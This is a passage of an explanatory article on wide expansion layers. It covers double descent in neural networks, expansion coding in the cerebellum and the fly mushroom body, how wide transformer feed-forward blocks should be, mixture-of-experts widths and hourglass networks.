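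Ordinary trained networks also show the peak when labels are noisy. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports it as image classifiers get wider, with 20% of the training labels wrong. With cleaner data, width may make little difference to generalisation. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the gap between training and test error stayed close to 2 percentage points as fully connected networks widened from 64 to 1,024 units, while a classical measure of capacity rose 2.5-fold.

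Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale, perhaps because normal training already includes enough regularisation. Wilson also notes that many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens, so they never get near the threshold.

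Overfitting returns when a language model is trained repeatedly on the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on several passes through 200 million tokens. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With about 30 times as much weight decay, error fell steadily as model size increased. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that strong weight decay reduces overfitting on repeated data by about 70%.

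Even with the stronger weight decay, the benefit of making the model larger was limited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43 on new text. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss.

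## What do brain circuits with large expansion layers show?

The random-features model, in which only the readout learns, is also the classical model of several brain circuits. The best studied are the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and the mushroom body, which insects use to learn about smells. In both, a small set of input fibres connects to a much larger set of cells, whose signals converge on a few output cells. Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues (2025), in *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures*, point out that many distantly related animals have evolved this structure, which suggests that the expansion is useful.

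### Cells and connections

In the cerebellum, mossy fibres carry the inputs, granule cells form the expanded layer, and Purkinje cells are the readouts. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) gives approximate numbers for the cells that feed a single Purkinje cell in the cat. The numbers are larger in humans. Each Purkinje cell receives about a million connections from granule cells, and the brain's 50 billion granule cells make up more than half of its neurons, according to *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026).

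In the fruit fly, each type of smell receptor has its own channel. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025) reports about 52 channels. Around 100 projection neurons carry signals from these channels to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the fly's counterpart of granule cells.

| | Cat cerebellum, one Purkinje cell | Fruit fly mushroom body |
|---|---|---|
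| Inputs | 7,000 mossy fibres | 52 channels, 100 projection neurons |
| Expanded layer | 200,000 granule cells | 2,000 Kenyon cells |
| Expansion ratio | 29 | 38 from channels, 20 from projection neurons |
| Inputs to each expanded cell | about 4 | about 7 |
| Source of the error signal | climbing fibre | dopamine neurons |

Only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour. *Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three reasons. Each cell receives a random mixture of channels, it needs several active inputs to fire, and a single large inhibitory neuron suppresses the cells that respond weakly. (Dasgupta and Tosh's expand-and-sparsify code is a simplified version of this circuit.)

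The width of the layer can vary a good deal between individuals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared wiring maps of two fly brains and found almost twice as many Kenyon cells of the most common type in one as in the other. Differences in the amount of excitatory input seemed to compensate for this.

### The Marr–Albus theory

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that cerebellar granule cells make similar inputs easier to tell apart. A granule cell fires only when several of its mossy fibre inputs are active together, so it responds to a combination of them. Two stimuli that share many active fibres share fewer active combinations. A Purkinje cell can therefore learn a response to one stimulus with less effect on its response to the other. In the classical theory, its climbing fibre guides changes to its connections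 from the granule cells, while the connections from mossy fibres to granule cells stay fixed.

Suppose that each stimulus activates 30% of the mossy fibres, and that a granule cell with four random inputs fires when at least three are active. (That threshold matches the experimental estimate in Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*.) The probability that the cell fires is

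4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084

so the coding level falls from 30% in the input to about 8% in the granule cells. If two stimuli have half of their active fibres in common, the same kind of calculation shows that they have only 22% of their active granule cells in common. If the cell needs all four inputs, the coding level is 0.8% and the overlap is 6%.

The theory also covers timing. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye, and it learns to blink just before the puff. Diedrichsen and McDougle explain that different granule cells respond at different times after the tone. The Purkinje cell can pick out those active shortly before the puff, even though the tone itself doesn't indicate how much time has passed.

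### Random expansion amplifies noise

An animal never receives exactly the same input twice. Two sniffs of one odour might share 90% of their active fibres, and the expansion separates them too:

| Active input fibres in common | Active granule cells in common, threshold 3 of 4 | Active granule cells in common, threshold 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (different stimuli) | 22% | 6% |
| 90% (same stimulus twice) | 76% | 66% |

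In *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) analysed this problem for clustered inputs, where each cluster contains noisy versions of one stimulus scattered around a centre. In their model, random weights connect the inputs to a larger layer, a threshold sets the coding level, and a readout learns to sort the clusters into two categories. They found that the expansion amplifies the variation within each cluster, and that sparser layers amplify it more.

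In a lecture on this work, *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, Sompolinsky measures noise on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for unrelated ones. In his example, a single random layer raises the noise from 0.2 to 0.6. Even with half the cells active, the model still raises it to about 0.41.

The low dimension of the input also makes some pairs of stimuli closer together than random patterns would be. When random weights and a threshold expand 100 inputs to 1,000 cells, the activity spreads over all 1,000 directions, but 100 of them have more variance than they would if the patterns were random. Sparse activity reduces the resulting excess overlap but increases the noise, so the readout makes the fewest errors when an intermediate fraction of cells is active.

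The two problems limit how much width can help. Without noise, widening the layer keeps reducing the error. Sompolinsky reports that with noisy inputs, the error levels off above zero however large the layer becomes, which he and his colleagues had not expected. One explanation, based on the kernel, is that adding random cells brings the measured overlap between two patterns closer to its average, which already includes the amplified noise.

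Connections that reflect the input's structure work better than random ones. Babadi and Sompolinsky assigned a random sparse set of cells to each cluster of stimuli and strengthened the connections to those cells from the inputs active at the cluster's centre. A noisy version of the central stimulus then activates nearly the same cells as the original, so the layer reduces noise instead of amplifying it. The layer also reduces the excess overlap between stimuli.

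However, the comparison favours the structured layer. Mao and Ryali, in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, object that this layer requires the centre of every cluster, which is in some ways more information than the labels provide. They also note that its advantage in overlap disappears as the number of clusters grows. Widening the structured layer also eventually stops reducing the error, although the error levels off at a lower value.

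### Few inputs to each cell

Granule cells and Kenyon cells have remarkably few inputs. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) worked out how many would give the expanded layer the highest dimension, measured by the participation ratio. For M cells with equal variance, the definition of the participation ratio reduces to

PR = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between two cells. If r² is 0.001, then 200,000 cells have a participation ratio of about 995, and no number of further cells can raise it above 1,000. Beyond a certain width, the only way to raise the dimension is to make the cells less correlated.

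The fly's numbers show why an intermediate number of inputs is best. With 50 input channels and one input per cell, there could be only 50 kinds of cell. Two inputs allow 1,225 combinations and seven allow about 100 million, far more than there are cells in the layer. But more inputs also make the cells more alike. On average, two cells with seven random inputs each share one input, while two cells with 25 each share half. If the total number of connections is limited, more inputs per cell also means fewer cells, since 14,000 connections can supply 2,000 cells with seven inputs each or 1,000 cells with 14.

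Xie and colleagues report that, in models of the cerebellum, the best number of inputs per granule cell is about four, as in real granule cells. When a tenth of the cells are active, the dimension of their activity also stops rising at an expansion ratio of about 30, which is roughly the real ratio. These matches support the idea that evolution has favoured high dimension, though the calculations assume uncorrelated inputs and random categories.

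Cayco-Gajic and colleagues tested how wiring affects learning speed when neighbouring mossy fibres tend to be active together. They modelled a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. The local expansion ratio, counted from terminals instead of whole fibres, is only 2.9. They then trained a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, to sort activity patterns into random classes, using either the granule cells or the mossy fibres as input.

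The expansion made learning up to eight times faster when each granule cell had two to five inputs. When each had 16, the perceptron sometimes learned more slowly from the granule cells than from the mossy fibres, although the layer was just as wide.

Correlations between granule cells explained the difference. Sparse activity did not, because both kinds of wiring reduced the fraction of active cells by similar amounts. Densely wired cells share many inputs, so their activity becomes correlated. If every cell received every input with equal weights, all the cells would respond identically. Sparse wiring avoids most of this correlation, and the firing threshold removes some of the correlation already present in the input. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues conclude that expansion and correlation matter more than sparse activity.

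The speed-up was largest when many mossy fibres were active. In a more detailed simulation, *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* (2025), complex and highly active inputs also made patterns easier to recognise from granule-cell activity.

### Random categories and smooth movements

Random categories are a convenient test, but much of what the cerebellum learns is smooth. A small change in the angle of an elbow should cause a small change in the predicted position of the hand. Xie and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of task in one model:

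h = ReLU(Jx − θ)

Here x contains the task variables, such as joint angles and velocities, J is a matrix of random weights, and h is the activity of the granule cells. All cells have the same threshold θ, and raising it lowers the coding level. Training fits only the readout, by least squares.

In the random task, the network used 10,000 granule cells to learn arbitrary categories for 1,000 random inputs with 50 variables each. The test inputs were noisy copies of the training inputs. The best coding level was below 0.1, even when the researchers changed the number of inputs, the number of variables or the amount of noise.

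In the smooth tasks, the inputs were points on a sphere in three dimensions, and the target varied continuously over the sphere. The network had 200,000 granule cells but was trained on only 30 examples, and the test points could be anywhere on the sphere. The best coding level was much higher than in the random task when the target changed slowly, and lower when it changed quickly. The difference was greatest when there were few training examples.

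To see why, suppose the readout learns from a single example to output 1 for one stimulus, using the smallest possible weights. Its output for a second stimulus is the kernel value of the pair divided by the kernel value of the first stimulus with itself. If each cell is either on or off, this ratio is the share of the first stimulus's active cells that the second also activates. For two stimuli with half their active fibres in common, the output would be 0.22 with the lower threshold in the earlier example and 0.06 with the higher one. This output is interference if the second stimulus belongs to an unrelated category, but a reasonable guess if the target is smooth.

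For many examples, Xie and colleagues use the kernel's eigenvalues λ, as in the account of which functions a wide layer learns from few examples. If the target has coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, then

error = C₁ × [(c₁/(C₂ + λ₁))² + (c₂/(C₂ + λ₂))² + …]

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every term. On a sphere, the terms run from slowly varying functions to rapidly varying ones. A dense code gives relatively larger eigenvalues to the slow functions, and a sparse code gives relatively larger ones to the fast functions. Random categories depend mainly on fast functions, because nearby inputs can have opposite labels.

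Dimension alone therefore does not predict performance. In this model, extra dimensions helped only on tasks that required them. Lowering the coding level raised the participation ratio throughout the range studied, but it made slowly varying targets harder to learn.

The best anatomy depended much less on the task. A small number of inputs per cell worked best for all the smooth targets. With enough training examples, the error kept falling as the expansion ratio approached 30, even when 700 input fibres carried only three task variables. Connecting each granule cell to just four fibres barely hurt performance, as long as each fibre carried a mixture of variables. If each fibre carried only one variable, performance fell sharply because too many granule cells responded to the same thing.

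Xie and colleagues then modelled four specific behaviours:

| Animal or system | What the model learns | Coding levels that work well |
|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | Movement of the hand over the next 0.2 seconds | Much higher than for random categories |
| Fruit fly | Whether an odour is good or bad | Below 0.1 |
| Electric fish | A signal that cancels the fish's own electric pulse | Relatively high |
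| Eye reflex that compensates for head movement | A Purkinje cell's response to head velocity | A wide range |

For the electric fish, the coding level estimated from the biology was close to the point where denser activity stopped helping much. The theory's prediction for the fly also agrees with recordings. However, the theory is limited by its assumptions that the granule-cell layer is infinitely wide, the inputs are evenly distributed, and the Purkinje cell finds the best possible linear readout.

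### Recordings from granule cells

Granule cells are tiny and tightly packed, so for decades nobody could record from many of them at once. When this became possible, several groups found dense activity during movement, contrary to the Marr–Albus theory, which predicts sparse activity. The results for smooth tasks offer a way to reconcile these recordings with the theory, since an expanded layer can be useful without being sparse.

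Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) recorded 543 granule cells in six young zebrafish while the fish followed moving bars with their eyes (*Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*). A substantial fraction of the cells responded at any given time. A simple model based on the bars' velocity fitted 187 cells well.

The granule cells' responses resembled those of the units in the three-point example. Many neurons in the pathways that feed the cerebellum increase their firing for movement in one direction and decrease it for the other, roughly like x. Few granule cells did this. Some responded to movement in only one direction, like ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x), and others responded the same way to both directions, like |x|. A Purkinje cell could therefore linearly combine functions of velocity that were rare in the granule cells' inputs.

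It has been harder to establish whether the activity of the granule cells as a whole is high-dimensional. In *Cerebellum as a kernel machine*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2022) describe recordings in which the dimension fell during learning, as more cells came to represent the task. Diedrichsen and McDougle describe an early test of the theory, from 2019, as negative, but cite two later studies in its favour. Lanore and colleagues (2021) found high-dimensional activity, and Fleming and colleagues (2024) found a sparse code that combined different senses nonlinearly. According to Xie and colleagues, the sparse responses in the 2024 study appeared once the researchers had accounted for movement, so the same cells may use a sparse code for sensations and a dense one for movements.

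Recordings that include too few cells can also miss the reduced correlation. In simulations with strongly correlated inputs, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues needed more than half of the granule cells to detect it. Correlations between pairs of cells did not reveal it at all. This is another reason to treat low measured dimensions with caution, besides the limits that small samples place on the participation ratio.

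Experiments that change the coding level provide more direct evidence. Blocking inhibition of Kenyon cells in flies makes the cells' activity denser and the flies worse at telling odours apart. Blocking inhibition of granule cells in mice likewise makes activity denser and impairs eyeblink conditioning. Both results fit the prediction that sparse codes suit discrimination. Xie and colleagues' theory also predicts that making activity sparser should impair smooth movements, but they cite no experiment that tests this.

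*The cerebellum converts input data into a hyper low-resolution granule cell code* (2025) takes the minority view that information lies in the distribution of firing rates across a whole group of granule cells, not in which cells are active. Any large enough sample of active cells would then provide the same information. On this hypothesis, the number of granule cells would make the signal available to every Purkinje cell instead of creating new dimensions.

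### Connections that are not quite random

Most of these models connect the inputs to the expanded layer at random. But electron-microscope maps of the fly's mushroom body and part of the mouse cerebellum show weak structure in the connections. Some inputs have more connections than chance would predict, and some groups of inputs tend to connect to the same cells. In *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, Dorrell and Latham (2026) calculated that this structure makes functions easier to learn if they depend on the inputs with extra connections, or on groups of inputs that connect to the same cells.

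The effect is easiest to see without the activation function. For two inputs of equal variance, let s be the average squared strength of each input's connections, and c the average product of the two inputs' connection strengths onto the same cell. The kernel's eigenvalue is then proportional to s + c for the sum of the inputs and s − c for their difference. Grouping the inputs raises c, so the circuit needs fewer examples to learn a response to their sum and more to learn a response to their difference. Dorrell and Latham describe earlier simulations in which the fly's wiring produced a similar trade-off, improving performance on some odour tasks and worsening it on others.

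In the fly, this structure develops without neural activity, so it is probably genetic. It may favour the distinctions that flies most often need, but Dorrell and Latham assume this and don't test it. The wiring also seems close to random. Xie and colleagues note that models based on electron-microscope data differ only modestly in dimension from randomly wired ones.

The expanded layer can also learn. Rudelt and colleagues review evidence that connections from mossy fibres to granule cells strengthen when input is strong and inhibition is weak, and weaken when inhibition dominates. In honey bees and flies, pairing an odour with sugar a few times increases the Kenyon cells' response to that odour within 5 to 15 minutes. In flies, forming a long-term memory of an odour increases the number of Kenyon cells that respond to it.

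These changes contradict the assumption that only the readout learns, but they are compatible with a random expansion being a useful starting point. Bae and colleagues simulated layers whose cells responded to particular stored inputs, and these usually classified better than random projections. But the random layer ranked second when there were only five cells and half of the input dimensions were irrelevant. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, training a sparse expansion helped less as the layer widened. If brains behave similarly, learning in the expanded layer should still help a little at expansion ratios of 20 to 40.

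Those experiments trained the expansion layer for one task at a time, but the same granule cells may have to support many tasks. Rudelt and colleagues distinguish changes caused by repeated stimulation alone from changes that also require a signal such as reward. Current theories do not explain well how these two kinds of change interact.

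## How wide should the feed-forward layer of a transformer be?

The fly's mushroom body expands its smell channels about 38 times, but most transformers expand each token's vector by a factor of between 2.5 and 6. Let d be the length of that vector and D the number of hidden units in the feed-forward block. The block replaces the vector x with

x + W_down σ(W_up x + b₁) + b₂

W_up widens the vector and W_down contracts it. The block's output is added to x, so the block only has to compute a correction to x. Training adjusts both matrices, unlike in a fixed random expansion.

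### Hidden units as a memory

Row i of W_up is a list of d numbers, kᵢ, and column i of W_down is another, vᵢ. Leaving out the biases, the block adds

σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(k_D·x)v_D

to the residual stream. Each hidden unit compares x with its key kᵢ and, if the match is good enough, adds its value vᵢ. Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed this reading in 2021, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They found that keys responded to recognisable patterns in text, and that values in the later layers tended to favour the words likely to come next. On this reading, D is the number of entries in the memory.

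Later research supports the idea that feed-forward blocks store facts, but this is probably not their only job. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (Ikeda, Yano and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2022 in which particular hidden units were important for recalling facts, and one from 2024 in which the blocks helped to adapt a token's vector to its context. Counting facts would therefore not be enough to choose D.

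### Counting the weights

W_up and W_down have D × d weights each, so the feed-forward block has 8d² weights when D = 4d. Standard attention has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. At d = 4,096, that is about 134 million weights per layer for the feed-forward block and 67 million for attention.

Most recent models use a gated block, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Expressive Feedforward Layers*, write as

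W₃(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit now has two keys, and the product of the two matches determines how much of its value the block adds. With three matrices the block has 3Dd weights, so D = 8d/3 gives 8d² again.

The hidden layer is 2.67 times as wide as the input in LLaMA and 4 times as wide in GPT-2, but at the same input width d, both feed-forward blocks have about 8d² weights. This is because LLaMA's block is gated and has three weight matrices, while GPT-2's plain block has two. A gated block with a ratio of 4 has 12d² weights, as many as a plain block with a ratio of 6.

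Attention blocks have also become smaller in many models, because several heads share the same keys and values. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-3.2-1B have 4.8 times as many weights as its attention blocks, compared with 2 times in the standard design.

### How much the ratio matters

The factor of 4 goes back to the original transformer of 2017, which expanded 512 numbers to 2,048. By the time of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, it was standard. They tested how much it mattered by changing D while keeping the total number of parameters fixed, which means that d has to change too. With a plain block and an expansion ratio of r, a layer has (4 + 2r)d² weights. For a budget of about 201 million weights per layer, the options include:

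| Expansion ratio | Residual stream d | Hidden units D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,793 | 5,793 |
| 2 | 5,017 | 10,033 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 3,173 | 25,382 |

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of model shapes. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A few per cent still matters, because doubling the number of parameters in the same experiments lowered the loss by only about 5%. A 3% reduction is therefore equivalent to making the model about 1.5 times as large.

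A smaller experiment also found little difference between ratios. Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, trained models with about 323 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The model with a ratio of 4 had a loss of 3.001, and the model with a ratio of 2 and a wider residual stream had a loss of 3.013. He trained each model only once, so the gap could be chance. Removing the feed-forward layers made a much larger difference, raising the loss to 3.333 in a model with the same number of parameters.

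Bian and colleagues searched more systematically, training over 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At a fixed size and depth, the loss followed a U-shaped curve as they moved weights from attention to the feed-forward blocks. They then compared the best shapes they found with those of LLaMA-3.2, training both on 100 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Expansion ratio in LLaMA-3.2 | Loss | Expansion ratio in the new model | Loss |
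|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 2.803 | 1.6 | 2.782 |
| 3 billion | 2.67 | 2.625 | 1.1 | 2.606 |

The new models did better with much narrower hidden layers, but they also had wider residual streams and more attention weights, so the ratio was not the only difference. The gains were also below 1%. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that performance changes little when the ratio is moderately above or below its best value.

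Speed is one reason to use wider feed-forward blocks. When a model generates text, attention uses stored keys and values for every earlier token, whereas a feed-forward block uses only the current token's vector. Bian and colleagues found that models of the same size ran faster when a larger share of their weights was in the feed-forward blocks. A company that expects heavy use of its model might therefore choose a wider hidden layer than the one that minimises loss.

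Google's Gemma 4 31B, a recent model without experts, still uses the old factor of four. It expands 5,376 numbers to 21,504, according to ApX, a website that lists model specifications. If its feed-forward blocks are gated, as in earlier Gemma models, they have 347 million weights per layer, or 20.8 billion over 60 layers. That is about 70% of the 29.3 billion parameters that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists for the model outside its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

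### Strong and weak directions

A wider hidden layer can spread its activations over more directions, but training might leave most of them almost unused. To find out, Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters on web text. For each size they kept d fixed and tried eight expansion ratios from 1 to 8. They then calculated the covariance of the hidden activations, after the activation function, and fitted a power law to each measure of dimension:

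dimension ∝ D^β

The effective rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with β at 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 in the three model sizes. The participation ratio grew roughly as the square root of the width, with β at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41. In the 130-million-parameter model, widening the layer from 1 to 8 times the width of its input raised the effective rank from 135 to 1,257 but the participation ratio only from 14 to 53. Because the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance, Jha and Reagen conclude that widening the layer mainly adds such directions.

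The square root is only a rough description. The uncertainty in β was ±0.78 for the smallest model and ±0.67 for the largest, so the data for both are consistent with no growth. In the smallest model, the participation ratio stayed between 10 and 21 until the layer was 6 times as wide as its input, then jumped to 48 at 7 times.

Jha and Reagen suggest that returns diminish beyond a ratio of about 2.67 to 4, and that the best widths are narrower than those in common use. They base this on an index that combines the two measures of dimension. The perplexities in their appendix give a different impression:

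| Expansion ratio | 70M: participation ratio | 70M: effective rank | 70M: perplexity | 250M: participation ratio | 250M: effective rank | 250M: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 112 | 38.6 | 20 | 221 | 26.7 |
| 2.67 | 14 | 271 | 34.2 | 26 | 514 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 338 | 32.4 | 29 | 717 | 23.3 |
| 6 | 11 | 344 | 31.1 | 23 | 764 | 22.5 |

In the smallest model, the participation ratio was the same when the feed-forward layer was six times as wide as its input as when the two were equally wide, yet perplexity was almost a fifth lower. In the largest model, the participation ratio dropped as the layer widened from four to six times its input, while predictions kept improving. So a flat participation ratio does not mean that the added units are useless.

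On the key-value reading, a layer can have a low participation ratio and effective rank even if all its units store something useful. Suppose ten units are each active for half of all tokens, 3,000 are each active for one token in 10,000, and every active unit has an activation of 1. If the units are independent, each common unit has a variance of 0.25 and each rare one a variance of about 0.0001. The participation ratio is then 12.5 and the effective rank about 26, although the layer has 3,010 units. A rare unit adds almost nothing to the variance, but it may supply a fact the model needs for the token that activates it. W_down can also give large weights to a direction with little variance. In the three-point example, the direction that separated the classes was the one with less variance.

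This doesn't prove that the weak directions in real models hold rare facts. Some could be noise, and perplexity may have fallen simply because the wider models had more parameters. Going from a ratio of 1 to 6 multiplies the feed-forward weights by six, and using the same weights for extra layers or a wider residual stream might have helped more. Jha and Reagen's results show that the extra units helped, but not that they were the best use of the added parameters. The experiments by Bian and colleagues are better evidence on how to divide parameters within a model, because they kept the total fixed.

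The spectrum is more useful for detecting failed training. Transformers normalise the residual stream, rescaling its vectors to a standard size, either before or after each block. With normalisation after the blocks, the 250-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 27.1 at a ratio of 1 but 1,428 at a ratio of 2.67. Nearly all the variance in the wider layer had collapsed into one or two directions. When Jha and Reagen also normalised the feed-forward weights, training became stable and the added width was useful. Perplexity fell to 25.1 at a ratio of 2.67 and was 24.3 at a ratio of 4.

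### Moving width between layers

Standard transformers give every layer the same expansion ratio. Ikeda and colleagues tested this convention by removing some layers' feed-forward blocks and widening the rest to keep the total number of parameters nearly the same. Their models had 12, 24 or 40 layers and an initial ratio of 3.5. They trained each version from scratch, with the remaining blocks near the input, in the middle or near the output.

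Putting all the width into a few layers made the models worse. Those with feed-forward blocks in only 10 to 30% of their layers had 2 to 19% higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard design. In the most extreme version of the 12-layer model, a single block held as many weights as twelve, which gave it an expansion ratio of 42. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that models with so few blocks apply too few nonlinear transformations, and that widening the remaining blocks can't make up for this.

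Removing fewer blocks helped, and models with the width concentrated in the middle 70% of layers, at a ratio of about 5, usually did better than the standard ones. At 1.2 billion parameters, they improved by an average of 1.3% over eight measures, compared with 0.7% when the blocks were in the first 70% of layers and 0.5% when they were in the last 70%. Accuracy on a test of factual recall rose by 3.1%.

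If the blocks are a memory, then, the model doesn't need part of it in every layer. Blocks in the middle can take over from those at either end. The gains are modest, and the best position varied with depth: in the 40-layer model with 570 million parameters, blocks in the first 90% of layers did slightly better than blocks in the middle 70%. But the experiments do show that one ratio for the whole model is a convenience, not an optimum. (Hourglass blocks and widened residual streams depart further from the standard shape.)

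### Computing only part of a very wide layer

If many hidden units matter only for rare tokens, running all of them for every token wastes computation. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids most of this computation. As *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains, it replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts. A linear map called the router scores each expert for the current token, and the model runs only the experts with the highest scores. Some designs also have shared experts, which run for every token.

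The experts' hidden units together form one wide hidden layer, in which the router sets most units to zero. This resembles the expand-and-sparsify code, which keeps only the largest activations. But that code requires computing every unit first, whereas the router selects whole groups of units in advance, so the model never computes the rest.

The table gives both widths for several open models. *SLEM* (2026) lists the dimensions of LFM2 and OLMoE, and *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists those of GPT-OSS and Qwen3. The other figures come from the developers' reports, *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

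| Model | d | Experts per layer | Hidden units in all | Hidden units computed per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 2,048 | 32 | 57,344 (28d) | 7,168 (3.5d) |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 65,536 (32d) | 8,192 (4d) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 32 | 92,160 (32d) | 11,520 (4d) |
| Solar Open | 4,096 | 129 | 165,120 (40d) | 11,520 (2.8d) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 98,304 (48d) | 6,144 (3d) |
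| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 257 | 526,336 (129d) | 14,336 (3.5d) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 385 | 1,182,720 (165d) | 21,504 (3d) |

These models compute a hidden width of 2.8 to 4 times d for each token, similar to models without experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro computes exactly as many hidden units per token as Gemma 4 31B, but selects them from more than a million. The total expansion ratios run from 28 to 165, which is within the range of the brain circuits or well above it.

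Most large open models now use this design. In a June 2026 ranking that Google DeepMind reproduces, 11 of the 13 open models use experts. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Tencent's Hy4, released on 20 November 2026, runs 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one in nearly every layer.

Two Google DeepMind models allow a rough comparison. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. In blind comparisons by human raters, it scored 1,438, against 1,451 for the 31-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The gap was larger on some difficult tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 8.7% and the 31-billion-parameter model scored 19.5%. The two models differ in more than their experts, so this is not a controlled test of width.

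Designers can also change the size of the experts without changing either width. Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, runs two of the eight experts in each layer, which allows 28 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into eight smaller ones and running 16 of the 64 keeps the total and computed widths the same but allows about 490 trillion combinations. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for small experts: a few large ones tend to learn the same common skills several times over. The smallest possible expert is a single hidden unit. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) comes close, with 1,024 rank-1 experts in each layer.

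The unused units still take up memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts account for about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 49 billion per token. Routing can also make training unstable. The developers traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make those values more extreme. They reduced the problem by limiting the size of the activations and, when a jump occurred, temporarily using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts.

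The extra capacity also brings back the risk of overfitting when data are scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than models without experts do. The smallest models in the study all use about 82 million parameters per token, but the one with the most experts has 765 million in total.

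## Should the expansion sit inside the blocks or between them?

In a standard transformer, each token's vector is wide only inside the feed-forward blocks, and the residual stream between them stays narrow. Several recent designs widen the stream instead, and some also make the hidden layers narrower than the stream.

Leaving out normalisation and biases, a standard feed-forward block computes

x ← x + W₂σ(W₁x)

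with more hidden units than x has numbers. An hourglass network first maps its input to a wider stream, z = W_in x. Each of its blocks then computes

z ← z + W₂σ(W₁z)

with fewer hidden units than z has numbers. A final matrix maps z to the output.

A block with a stream of 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 hidden units has 8 million weights, and so does an hourglass block with a stream of 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units. A single hourglass block of that size can change the stream in at most 1,000 directions, but later blocks can change it in others, and the 4,000-dimensional stream can represent them all. At first the data doesn't occupy the extra dimensions, because W_in is linear and can't raise the data's linear dimension. Narrow hidden layers don't limit what the network can approximate in principle, since enough residual blocks with one hidden unit each can approximate any integrable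 function.

### Hourglass blocks on images

*Rethinking the Shape Convention of an MLP* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best hourglass and standard networks at many sizes. The main tasks were removing noise from small images and sharpening low-resolution ones. Hourglass networks gave better results for their size on every task. On 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, an hourglass network with 66 million parameters removed noise as well as a standard network with 75 million. Both scored 22.31 decibels on a measure of how closely the restored image matches the original. For sharpening, an hourglass network with 58 million parameters matched a standard one with 87 million.

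The two shapes were less different than they sound, because neither expanded its input much. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the 66-million-parameter hourglass network widened them only to 3,546. Another hourglass network, with 67 million parameters, scored slightly higher with a stream of 3,075, three more than the input. The standard network had 3,075 hidden units on a stream of 3,072. The hourglass networks had about half as many hidden units per block, and they used some of the saved weights for a fourth or fifth block where the standard network had three.

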